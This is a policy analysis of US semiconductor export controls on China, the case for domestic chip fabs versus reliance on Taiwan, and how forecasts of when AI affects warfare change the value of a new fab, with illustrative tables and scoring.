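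He admitted that this would unleash Chinese AI and that a stricter equipment ban might push China to develop its own machines. The plan makes sense if powerful AI is 15 years away, because it would slow China's chip industry and the AI China gained in the meantime wouldn't yet be decisive, but if powerful AI is two years away, the plan would give China what it lacks.

The plan also assumes that China would accept renewed dependence. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) call the switch to Chinese chips irreversible, whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. Ma writes for Chinese state media, which have a reason to describe the controls as futile. But if the observers are right, selling chips would give up the short-term benefit of the controls without regaining the long-term benefit of Chinese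 dependence.

### Have the controls helped SMIC?

The controls have clearly given SMIC customers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC has a captive market for AI processors because it is China's only producer of 7 nanometre-class chips. Its fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue was up 36 percent from a year earlier. Liang and Li describe fifteen Chinese chip companies competing for its limited 7 nanometre capacity.

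Not all of SMIC's growth comes from advanced chips, however. Ma reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, and the company attributes the better-than-expected result to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use mature nodes. SMIC is also still small. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $13 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what TSMC plans to spend on plant and equipment in 2026.

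The harm to American companies is less clear. ICLE cites SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, which found that American equipment makers had some of their best years in the first 24 months of the controls because orders from elsewhere replaced those lost in China.

Anthropic argues that the controls did not cause China's push for self-sufficiency, because Beijing started its main chip programmes years earlier. Anthropic is right about the motive, but the controls still help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a captive market. Rasser and Wolf expected the controls to strengthen China's determination but doubted that determination would be enough. By 2022 China had fallen well short of targets it set in 2015, and corruption had hurt the industry.

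Export controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while making it harder to supply them. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in early 2026 that the company had bought some important machines but couldn't get the supporting equipment, so they might not form working production lines that year (Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*). Money from customers doesn't solve that problem quickly, but over ten years it might, if it pays for Chinese companies to make the missing equipment.

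### The years between short and long timelines

Some supporters of the controls think the period between three and fifteen years from now matters most, though people often argue as if powerful AI must come either before or after it. These supporters think China probably can't catch up in chipmaking before 2035, so controls would be valuable if AI starts to have military effects at any time before then. The controls could also leave the United States with an advantage afterwards, if it uses its better AI to design better chips and find better materials.

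This case holds even if some chips reach China. Suppose the United States has enough computing power to run ten times as many AI agents as China. If smuggling reduced that ratio to eight to one, the controls would be less effective but still useful.

Chinese investment has not overwhelmed Western production so far, but sceptics argue that it will have done so by the time powerful AI arrives, if that is after 2035. The industry association SEMI expected China to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan individually but less than their combined total of about $70 billion. China was also buying many of its machines from these allies.

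A country might also gain by waiting to impose controls. Rasser and Wolf discuss an estimate that the computing needed for the largest training runs doubles about every ten months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in five years, so cutting off chips later might hurt a rival much more. An early ban also gives the rival time to prepare. They answer that nobody can forecast the best moment to cut off a rival, especially one that hides its progress, and that new methods may need less computing. Their answer is persuasive if AI is already militarily useful, but less so for someone who is confident that AI won't matter much before 2040.

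### What China can make now

Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. Chipmaking matters most for estimating when China could catch up, and its quality and quantity have to be measured separately.

SMIC's chips are still in the 7 nanometre class and well behind in efficiency, judging by the teardown Lee reported. Huawei partly compensates by joining two processors in one package. Patel points out that this doesn't close the gap, because Nvidia can do the same with better processors.

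How many advanced chips China makes is harder to establish. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output at the 7 and 5 nanometre level below 20,000 wafers a month, citing unnamed sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. SemiAnalysis, quoted by Tom's Hardware, modelled about 50,000 for 2025. The bank UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 for all chips at 28 nanometres and below, which fits the lower figure better.

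The table below compares these figures and China's targets with output at the newest nodes. It assumes, for illustration, that one Chinese wafer provides a quarter as much computing power as one of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers, because fewer transistors fit on it and more of the chips fail.

| Chinese output, 7 and 5 nm classes | Wafers a month | Equivalent in 3 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, Nikkei's sources | Under 20,000 | Under 5,000 |
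| 2025, SemiAnalysis model | About 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Target for 2027 or 2028 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Target for 2030 | 600,000 | 150,000 |

TSMC was making about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres in the first half of 2026, so even if China met its 2030 target, it would only match what one TSMC node produced four years earlier. The target looks very ambitious for an industry that can't equip all its current lines. But it also suggests how China could catch up in total computing power without catching up in technology, by making a huge number of worse chips.

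Current trends point the other way. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei could double its output and still fall to 2 percent if Nvidia quadrupled its own. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

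The chips are good enough to be useful, though. In December 2026 DeepSeek announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is evidence about inference, which is easier than training to move to a new chip, but most military uses need inference.

### When could China make its own EUV machines?

When China catches up in chip quality depends mostly on its access to EUV lithography. Without it, SMIC must rely on repeated exposures, which in theory might take it as far as the 2 nanometre class. Thompson doubts that SMIC can get meaningfully beyond 7 nanometres this way.

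According to Patel, all of China's 7 and 14 nanometre capacity in March 2026 used ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. He was sure that China would make such machines entirely by itself by 2030. He guessed that it would make about 100 a year, though he called this a shot in the dark. ASML makes hundreds a year now. He also expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many.

It takes years to turn a working EUV machine into one that fabs can use for mass production. Patel recalls that ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years because the early machines were too inaccurate and unreliable. If China has a working machine in 2030 and takes as long as ASML did, its fabs will start using EUV in volume between 2035 and 2037.

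China might be faster, because it knows that EUV works and can study how ASML did it. But ASML could buy the world's best lenses and lasers, while China has to develop its own. And Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to make Chinese lithography machines, still had almost no share of the market in 2025.

The estimate also fits China's reported plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China expects to take ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it would use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep its AI models within one or two years of American ones, and try to win on applications.

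By 2036 TSMC and its competitors will have moved on too, so China's first EUV chips would still be several nodes behind. If each node gives 33 to 43 percent more computing per watt, as TSMC expects of its next one, a country four nodes behind would get about a quarter to a third as much computing per watt. That is a serious handicap in a small drone, but in a data centre, a country with cheap chips and plenty of power could make up for it by running more chips. China could therefore catch up in military uses that need many copies of a model before it has the best chips.

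Patel warns that forecasts as far out as 2035 have enormous error bars. A breakthrough in Chinese EUV could let China catch up several years sooner, and stricter controls on parts and servicing could delay it. I would still be surprised if China made comparable chips in comparable numbers before 2033, or if the lead lasted unchanged until 2045.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies have avoided some of the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

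This should work even faster than a ban on sales, since a customer loses access when its contract ends. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access completely. The rule may be hard to enforce because a customer can rent through an intermediary.

On a long timeline, the rule has the drawback Thompson described. A company that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has one more reason to order from Huawei, which sends more business to SMIC. The United States has also been inconsistent. In the spring, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticised it for relaxing controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. Such inconsistency can motivate China to replace American chips while denying it few of them.

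### If AI spreads slowly, does it matter who makes the chips?

Another objection is that a lead in chipmaking may matter less than it seems, even if it lasts. If AI has no sudden takeoff and adds 1 to 5 percentage points a year to economic growth, then after ten years a country that uses AI well would have an economy 10 to 63 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a big advantage, but it would build up slowly, and AI models would spread around the world long before it became decisive. A country that lets its factories and hospitals use AI would gain more than one that makes the chips but keeps them from being put to good use.

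People who make this argument compare chips to oil. Extracting and refining oil made some companies very rich, but the countries that gained most in the long run used oil to build industries. Oil is also hard to withhold, and Russia still sells large amounts to India and China despite Western sanctions. On this view, a chip ban works like a tax because it raises the price of chips for Chinese buyers, who will keep finding ways to pay as long as AI is profitable enough.

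Supporters of controls answer that raising a rival's costs can be worthwhile. Under sanctions, Russian oil sold for roughly $15 to $20 a barrel below the international benchmark in 2024 and 2025, and Russia had to pay for longer routes and a fleet of tankers to evade them. Chips should be easier to control than oil, because many countries produce oil but only ASML sells EUV machines. Oil also mattered directly in the Second World War, when armies without fuel couldn't move, however productive their economies were.

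China seems to be acting on the idea that using AI matters more than producing it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China spreads cheap AI models that are nearly as good as the best, and combines them with its strength in wireless networks and manufactured devices. Rhodium attributes this focus largely to the chip shortage caused by export controls. China may therefore be getting better at using AI partly because it can't get enough computing power to lead in producing it.

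The objection is strong for ordinary economic growth, and it is consistent with Ding and Dafoe's view that general-purpose technologies strengthen armed forces mainly through the wider economy. It is weaker for a military crisis, because the Chinese military can't rely on American data centres in a war with the United States, even if Chinese factories can use American AI models in peacetime. So if AI develops gradually, a government has less reason to try to dominate chipmaking, but it still needs to control enough chips to keep its armed forces running.

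### Weapons that start now

Long timelines strengthen the case for a chipmaking lead in one way, by leaving time for new chips to get into weapons. Engineers might choose the processor for a 2039 weapon in about 2030. China is unlikely to have EUV in volume by then, so they could pick a chip that China can't match.

China could shorten the gap by buying weapons faster and choosing its own processor as late as 2033. But if its best process that year is 5 nanometre class and the American engineers chose TSMC's A14, due in 2028, the American weapon's chip would still be three nodes newer and would probably do more than twice as much computing per watt.

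The advantage could then last as long as the weapons stay in service, even if China's fabs catch up in 2036. It would not extend to weapons that start development in the late 2030s, when designers in both countries might have similar chips to choose from. It also depends on American engineers choosing the newest chips in 2030, and the Pentagon's weapons programmes have rarely done that.

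## Do the factories have to be on home soil?

Some factories probably do have to be on home soil, but far fewer than American officials are asking for. The armed forces need so few leading-edge chips that a small share of one American fab's output, plus a modest stockpile, could supply them in a crisis. The civilian economy needs far more, and nothing the United States can build this decade will replace Taiwan's output.

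### Location is only one thing to want

A government that worries about its chip supply may want any of four things, and it can have each one without the others:

- Territory: fabs inside its borders. TSMC's Arizona fabs are on American soil, but a Taiwanese company owns them and develops its new nodes in Taiwan.
- Ownership: a chipmaker of its own nationality. Micron is American, but it moved memory production overseas to collect foreign subsidies, according to American Affairs.
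- Know-how: the ability to develop the next node. IBM gave up its fabs in 2015, yet its researchers made a 2 nanometre test chip in 2021.
- Assured access: confidence that friendly countries will keep selling. Britain has no leading-edge fab or chipmaker, so it relies on this alone.

Fabs at home don't guarantee access either. The National Academies describe a chip the Air Force needed to make GPS harder to jam. Engineers designed it quickly, but officials spent years on the paperwork to justify using an American plant. Only Intel and GlobalFoundries were eligible, and neither was making the world's most advanced chips.

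Having fabs on home soil matters most in a blockade, while domestic ownership matters more if a foreign company or its government might stop investing. Know-how matters over a longer period, because a fab is state of the art for only three to five years, and a country that can't develop the next node will then need foreign help again.

### The case for building at home

Taiwan is about 80 miles from China. China's navy has 395 ships and the US Navy has 296, by American Affairs' count. American warships are larger on average, but they have to cover several oceans. China could stop the fabs without capturing them. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and its fabs need foreign chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade could halt production even if planes could still carry finished chips out.

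US intelligence agencies don't think China currently plans to invade Taiwan in 2027 or has a fixed date for taking control of it, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. That is reassuring about next year but not about the 2030s, when a fab approved now would be running.

A fab on American soil is also subject to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the Pentagon put its orders ahead of commercial ones. The Pentagon has no such power over a fab in Taiwan. Under the Act, orders rated "DO" go ahead of unrated orders, and orders rated "DX", which need the Defense Secretary's signature, go ahead of both.

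The National Academies suggest building on this law. The government would pay part of the cost of developing a node and building a fab. In an emergency, it could claim up to the same share of the fab's output, at commercial prices. The company could otherwise sell that capacity to anyone.

Even a small share of a fab's output would supply many chips. If the government had paid for 5 percent of a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, the size TSMC planned for its first Arizona plant, it could claim 1,000 wafers a month. At the chip sizes and yields assumed earlier, those wafers would provide about 40,000 large AI processors, or more than 400,000 missile processors, far more than missile makers could use.

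A priority order only moves the Pentagon up the queue. The wafers still take months, and the fab can't make a chip designed for another foundry's process. The Pentagon would have to prepare its designs for that fab before a crisis.

Home production also makes tampering harder. Someone with access to a fab or its masks could add a hidden circuit that disables a radar or leaks an encryption key, and testers would struggle to find it among billions of transistors. An American plant can vet its staff and keep secret designs away from outsiders, but it can't rule out a disloyal employee, and it loses control of any chip that goes to Taiwan for packaging. Most of the Pentagon's chips are standard commercial parts, so a saboteur at the factory usually wouldn't know which ones will end up in a weapon.

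### What an American fab can't provide

Taiwan limits the technology TSMC may use abroad. According to TechSpot, lawmakers amended the island's Industrial Innovation Act to control exports of new manufacturing technology. The original "N-1" policy let overseas fabs use technology one generation behind the best in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reported that officials were considering a stricter "N-2" version, which would require a two-generation gap. By January 2026, a CNBC story, republished by MEXC as *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut*, described N-2 as the rule.

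The effect of N-2 depends on how officials count generations. TSMC expects to start its A14 process in 2028, and its A16 process comes between A14 and the 2 nanometre node. If officials count A16 as a generation, Arizona could make 2 nanometre chips that year; otherwise, it could make only 3 nanometre chips. If the leading edge means the newest one or two nodes, N-2 taken literally would keep TSMC's American fabs permanently behind it.

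Taiwan's government can enforce these limits. It can reject or cancel overseas investments it thinks harm national security or the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. TSMC also needs the government's approval to send large sums to Arizona, and in July officials cleared $20 billion for a fab and a packaging plant there (Han (2026), *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion*). When TSMC then pledged another $100 billion for the United States, the government promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan (2026), *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*).

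TSMC would probably start new nodes in Taiwan even without the rule. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC that introducing a node requires hundreds of engineers to travel between its research teams and its factories. American Affairs proposes giving TSMC more federal money only if it reproduces both its Taiwanese process development and its production in the United States. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, but a centre that improves existing processes would not enable the United States to develop the next one.

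An American fab also depends on foreign materials and packaging. In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Impact of the CHIPS Act on Intel's Manufacturing Capacity*, Day, McCowan and Ruane (2025) conclude that complete independence is unrealistic because the industry relies on foreign countries for rare earths, other critical minerals and the last stages of production. The National Academies think that insisting on domestic sources for everything would be prohibitively expensive and would probably cause the United States to lose its technological lead. New packaging plants will help in a few years. Stockpiling chemicals would be cheaper than building an American factory for each one.

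Production in the United States costs 20 to 30 percent more than abroad, according to the National Academies, which attribute most of the gap to other governments' subsidies rather than to wages or inefficiency. Even a well-run American fab may therefore need a subsidy to match a Taiwanese one. But taxpayers would have to keep paying for as long as other governments do, and the CHIPS Act authorised funding for only five years.

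The last limit is scale. Jacobs projects that the United States will make about 10 percent of the world's chips in 2030. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so the US share of leading-edge output could be higher, but 10 percent is far below official goals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and the administration is aiming for half of world production, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, which draws on a Reuters report.

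TSMC's $265 billion American plan includes 12 plants, but the company is also building 13 in Taiwan. Huang said the first Arizona fab's yield was at least as good as that of TSMC's flagship plant in Taiwan, so quality isn't the obstacle. He named construction workers and infrastructure as the physical limits. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity on the island (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)). Kung has a political reason to reassure Taiwanese voters, but TSMC's construction plans support his view.

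### The Pentagon's search for a trusted chipmaker

The Pentagon has been trying to keep a trusted chip supplier at home since 2004, when it started a "trusted foundry" programme with IBM. It later added other companies. The programme tracks custom chips through design, mask-making, manufacturing and packaging so that the Pentagon knows who has handled them.

IBM could offer advanced manufacturing because it also made chips for its own computers and for other companies. But it didn't sell enough chips to keep up with the cost of new fabs, and in 2015 it handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries. The plants stayed in the United States, but their new owner was a company that the government of Abu Dhabi had created.

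In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nanometre process, which would have cost billions more and had too few likely customers. TSMC was already mass-producing 7 nanometre chips. This left the Pentagon's most advanced trusted supplier at 12 nanometres, and the Pentagon's orders were too small to change the decision. GlobalFoundries has continued to supply the Pentagon and has since signed a ten-year agreement worth $3.1 billion.

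By then the programme also had wider problems. Only 2 percent of the Pentagon's chips came from trusted suppliers, according to the National Academies. About 80 facilities were accredited, but only 16 were production lines, and many of those were the only source of what they made. Companies had to reorganise their work to meet the rules and often sold too little to justify the effort. In May 2020 the Pentagon official in charge of modernising its technology concluded that the approach had failed.

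Owning a fab had not solved the problem either. The Pentagon has a small one in California for parts that nobody else will make. Between January 2014 and July 2019, it spent $32.4 million on upkeep and used the fab for only five batches of wafers, which works out to about $6.5 million per batch. The National Academies note that the expense could still be good value if it keeps an important old weapon in service.

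This history helps explain why the National Academies think the Pentagon must choose between trusted and advanced chips while foreign companies lead. The Pentagon's strictest rules require American production and control over every step. The company with the best manufacturing process makes its chips in Taiwan, mixes many customers' work in the same fabs and won't reorganise those fabs for a buyer as small as the Pentagon. If the Pentagon insists on full control, it has to use older chips, because getting the newest ones means accepting commercial security practices.

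Checking the chips instead of the factory is one way to reduce the conflict. A method called quantifiable assurance would look for signs of tampering or poor quality in data that commercial fabs already collect. It would let the Pentagon use more suppliers, but in 2024 the plan was about three years behind Congress's schedule.

The other way is to help an American company catch up, as the Pentagon is doing with Intel's $3 billion Secure Enclave programme. The programme is meant to create production capacity designed specifically for military needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). It also draws on Intel's earlier packaging work for the Pentagon, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips*.

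Intel now makes 18A chips in Arizona, so the choice between trusted and advanced chips is less stark than in 2024. A weapons designer can have an American company make a custom 2 nanometre-class processor in the United States. The choice remains for AI chips, because Nvidia and most other designers still design theirs for TSMC's processes.

Secure Enclave has the same main weakness as the arrangement with IBM, because the Pentagon depends on one company whose future depends on commercial customers. The program's $3 billion is at most 15 percent of the cost of one fab, so it can't keep Intel at the leading edge if Intel doesn't win those customers.

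### Why the 2006 forecast was wrong

In 2006 the Defense Science Board forecast that US chipmaking would meet defence needs for another 10 to 20 years, even if the Far East were cut off. The forecast rested mainly on an argument about costs. Most of a wafer's cost is the depreciation of the fab's machines and buildings, and labour is a small part. Machines cost about the same everywhere, so Asia's lower wages would give it little advantage.

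The board was right about wages, but it didn't foresee how heavily other governments would subsidise the machines. If machines and buildings account for half the cost of a wafer, a government that pays 40 percent of their cost makes the wafer 20 percent cheaper. Capital is such a large share of the cost of chipmaking that subsidising it is a powerful way to attract fabs.

In 2007 the United States had 16 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. By 2022 it had 10 percent, and none of the capacity below 10 nanometres. That last figure slightly exaggerates the decline, because Intel was making chips in Arizona on a process it had called 10 nanometres, which roughly matched TSMC's 7-nanometre process. But Intel had fallen behind, partly through its own mistakes, and the board's forecast had depended on American companies staying competitive.

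The board had also advised the Pentagon to count new American fabs and offer incentives if there were too few. According to American Affairs, the government did not try to match foreign subsidies until the CHIPS Act, 16 years later. Today, a forecast that "10 percent is enough" or "Intel has caught up" could go wrong in the same way if nobody keeps checking it.

### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter a war?

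Moving fabs out of Taiwan might make a war more likely, which would defeat the purpose. According to the "silicon shield" argument, the fabs deter a Chinese attack in two ways. China would hurt its own economy by attacking, since it buys nearly half of Taiwan's chips, according to Sofokleous10's *Το μυστικό «όπλο» αξίας 10 τρισ. της Ταϊβάν* (2026). The United States also needs the chips, so it would have a reason to defend the island. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised the argument in 2021.

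Critics of the Arizona expansion worry about the second kind of protection. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said in January that the shield was "fracturing", according to Newsmax. Lutnick gave them more reason to worry that month when he suggested that Taiwan needed to keep President Trump happy because its protection depended on him.

One reply, which Sravan Kundojjala of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave to CNBC, is that the shield will remain strong until the end of the decade because Arizona's factories will trail Taiwan's by four to five years. The expected American share of output supports this view. If most American AI companies would still stop growing without Taiwan in 2030, the United States will have a strong economic interest in the island.

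In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) has the opposite worry, that TSMC's investments could draw the United States into a war by giving it a larger stake in Taiwan. He compares the investments to a bribe and argues that protecting chip factories is not a good enough reason to fight a nuclear-armed China near its own coast.

Both worries could be right at different times. As long as the Arizona fabs rely on Taiwan for packaging, engineers and new processes, a war would disrupt them, so each new plant adds to what the United States could lose. If the fabs became self-sufficient, America's economic reason to defend Taiwan would shrink. Goldstein should therefore want more independent American fabs, and Taiwan's government has a reason to keep them dependent.

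Export controls could weaken the other kind of protection, because a country that can't buy the best Taiwanese chips has less to lose if the fabs are destroyed. Ben Thompson of Stratechery used this argument to support letting Huawei return to TSMC. Taiwan, however, plans to make unauthorised shipments of restricted AI hardware to China a crime, which would bring its rules closer to American ones (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

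Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that this debate rests on a misunderstanding of how the shield works, since trade prevents war only when it involves things a country can neither replace nor seize. Russia invaded Ukraine despite its large energy trade with Europe, because it could sell the energy elsewhere and could capture land and resources.

The authors argue that China would have a good reason to invade if TSMC could make chips using only Taiwanese supplies, since it could take over the fabs and run them. But TSMC needs EUV machines from the Netherlands, optics and lasers from Germany, design software mostly from American companies, and chemicals from Japan. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the EUV machines remotely. China therefore couldn't run the fabs it captured. On this account, fabs in America do little harm to deterrence as long as the allies keep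 control of those supplies.

This is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to get the fabs. But China wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan had a chip industry, so its main motive would remain even if an invasion would leave the fabs worthless. China might even gain from their destruction, because it makes a small number of its own AI chips, while the American lead in AI computing depends on TSMC. The more important AI becomes, the more attractive it could be for China to deprive both sides of Taiwan's chips.

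The historical record doesn't show whether the shield works. China has not invaded Taiwan since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it didn't invade in the four decades before that either. Chips probably make an attack somewhat less attractive because China would have more to lose, but this effect is too uncertain to justify leaving all the fabs in Taiwan.

### Stockpiles, allied fabs and defending Taiwan

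Building new fabs in America is one of several competing ways to protect the chip supply. The estimates below are rough and use the prices and lead times given earlier.

| Option | Cost | Time until it helps | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New American fab | $20–30 billion, plus continuing subsidies | 4 to 5 years | Military needs and part of the economy |
| 5 percent claim on an American fab | $1–1.5 billion | 1 to 2 years, if the fab is running | Military needs |
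| Two-year Pentagon stockpile of chips under 28 nm | About $3 billion | About a year | Existing weapons |
| Three-month stockpile of all US chip needs | About $36 billion | Over a year | A short civilian shortage |
| Extra fab at an allied site | $20–30 billion, mostly from the company | About 2 years | Military needs and part of the economy |
| Defending Taiwan | No separate price | Forces already exist | The whole supply, if there is no war |

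A stockpile is the cheapest protection for existing weapons. US defence sales of chips under 28 nanometres came to roughly $1.4 billion in 2022, so two years' supply would cost about as much as Secure Enclave. But a stockpile contains only the chips somebody thought to buy. Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) would help, because engineers could decide how to use them after a war began.

Stockpiling for the whole economy makes less sense. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association put world sales at about $574 billion in 2022, so the American share would be about $144 billion a year. Three months' supply would cost about $36 billion, slightly less than all the manufacturing subsidies in the CHIPS Act. Companies would also stop making many of the products that use these chips within a year or two.

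AI chips age as quickly in a warehouse as in a data centre, so it is better to install them than to stockpile them. Pham and Scholten cite an estimate that the United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 percent. In an emergency, the US military could borrow some of the American share. American airlines already promise aircraft to the Pentagon for emergencies in return for its peacetime business, and cloud companies could make a similar promise about their data centres. This would meet the military's needs much better in a war lasting months than in one lasting several years.

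Allied fabs would avoid some of the American cost premium, and they could open sooner at sites with experienced staff. But besides TSMC, Samsung is the only foreign company at the leading edge, and South Korea is close to China and even closer to North Korea. TSMC's first plants in Japan and Germany are for older nodes. Moving a design to Samsung also takes a lot of work, although American Affairs reported in 2025 that Nvidia and Qualcomm were considering it for some 2 nanometre chips. Companies may therefore pay for part of this protection themselves.

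Defending Taiwan is the only option that could protect the full supply today. Its cost can't be assigned to chips alone, since the same ships and aircraft also help to protect Japan and the Philippines. It protects the supply only if it prevents a war, because the fabs would probably stop during the fighting even if Taiwan won. If deterrence failed, the United States would have to choose between losing the supply and fighting China, a nuclear power. American fabs or stockpiles would give it more time to decide.

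## For which AI timelines is a new factory worth most?

A new fab is worth most to someone who expects AI to change warfare after the fab opens and before China catches up in chipmaking. If American fabs take about four years to build, that period is roughly four to nine years from now. But someone who expects AI much sooner can value the fab just as highly if they think new chips will still matter after it arrives.

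### Two dates and three forecasters

The calculation below is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. A government approves a fab in early 2027, and the fab opens at the start of 2031, slightly faster than TSMC managed in Arizona. China makes comparable chips in comparable numbers from the start of 2036. Three forecasters accept both dates but disagree about the military effect date:

| Forecaster | Before 2031 | 2031 to 2036 | Later |
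|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Middle | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Late | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Suppose the fab counts only if the military effect date falls between 2031 and 2036, because it isn't open before then and China has similar chips afterwards. The fab's score is the probability in the 2031 to 2036 column, which is 25 percent for the early forecaster, 35 percent for the middle one and 20 percent for the late one.

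The value of a new fab can rise and then fall as timelines get longer. Two people may oppose the same subsidy, one because they expect AI to transform warfare in 2028 and the other because they don't expect it to until 2045. Evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than expected should make the first person value the fab more and the second value it even less. Someone who expects the change between those dates values the fab most, but still thinks it probably won't be at its most useful when the change comes.

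A fab that is already running also counts before 2031. It scores 85 percent for the early forecaster, 60 percent for the middle one and 30 percent for the late one, so its value falls steadily as timelines lengthen. The early forecaster should care much more about keeping existing fabs supplied and safe than about building another. For the late forecaster, an existing fab scores only 10 percentage points higher than a new one.

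### Do chips still matter after AI arrives?

These scores give a fab no value if it opens even a day too late, which is too harsh. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that once AI agents clearly create economic value, a country's economic power may depend on how many AI chips it has, and that domestic fabs can increase that number. On that view, chips made in 2031 would still be useful even if AI had transformed warfare in 2028.

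A fab could also be useful after China catches up, as insurance against losing Taiwan's output. Suppose, then, that the new fab keeps half its value if AI arrives before it opens and 0.3 of its value if AI arrives after China catches up. The early forecaster's score is:

0.5 × 60 + 1 × 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 59.5

The middle forecaster's score is also 59.5, and the late forecaster's is 46. Half of the early forecaster's score comes from the chance that the fab opens too late, while most of the middle forecaster's comes from the chance that it opens in time.

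The exact tie is an accident of the numbers, and small changes to them break it:

| Value kept if AI comes before the fab | Value kept if AI comes after catch-up | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 52 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 77.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 49 | 72 | 78 |

A new fab can be worth most under any of the three forecasters' timelines. Someone who expects a long contest in which each side runs as much AI as it can should use a number like 0.8 in the first column, which makes the fab most attractive on early timelines. Someone who expects the first country with powerful AI to win quickly should use a number near zero. These two people would still disagree about fabs even if they agreed on every date.

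### Trying a real forecast

Real forecasters spread their probability widely too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. He cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Kokotajlo gave AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later.

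If each term's probability is spread evenly, that forecast gives about a 46 percent chance that the ability arrives before 2031, 27 percent between 2031 and 2036, and 27 percent later. If armed forces then take two years to make use of it, the chances of a military effect in those periods become 28, 38 and 34 percent. That delay alone raises the chance that the new fab opens in time from 27 to 38 percent.

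The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since moved its forecasts to earlier dates, so these figures are out of date. They still show that someone with fairly short AI timelines can be a middle forecaster about warfare.

### Moving the dates by two years

Neither the opening date nor the catch-up date is certain. To see the effect of moving them, assume that each forecaster spreads probability evenly over the four years before 2031, the five years from 2031 to 2036, and the 20 years after that. The middle forecaster, for example, gives each year from 2031 to 2036 a 7 percent chance and each later year 2 percent. Scores are for the early, middle and late forecasters, in that order:

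| Dates | Fab counts only if it opens in time | Fab keeps part of its value (0.5 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 2031, catch-up 2036 | 25 / 35 / 20 | 59.5 / 59.5 / 46 |
| Opens 2029 | 55 / 47.5 / 25 | 74.5 / 65.8 / 48.5 |
| Opens 2033 | 15 / 21 / 12 | 54.5 / 52.5 / 42 |
| Catch-up 2034 | 15 / 21 / 12 | 52.5 / 49.7 / 40.4 |
| Catch-up 2038 | 26.5 / 39 / 27 | 60.6 / 62.3 / 50.9 |

If the fab opened in 2029, the early forecaster would value it most on either measure. That two-year schedule is close to what TSMC allows for its next fab in Tainan. So middle timelines favour a new fab partly because US fabs take so long to build.

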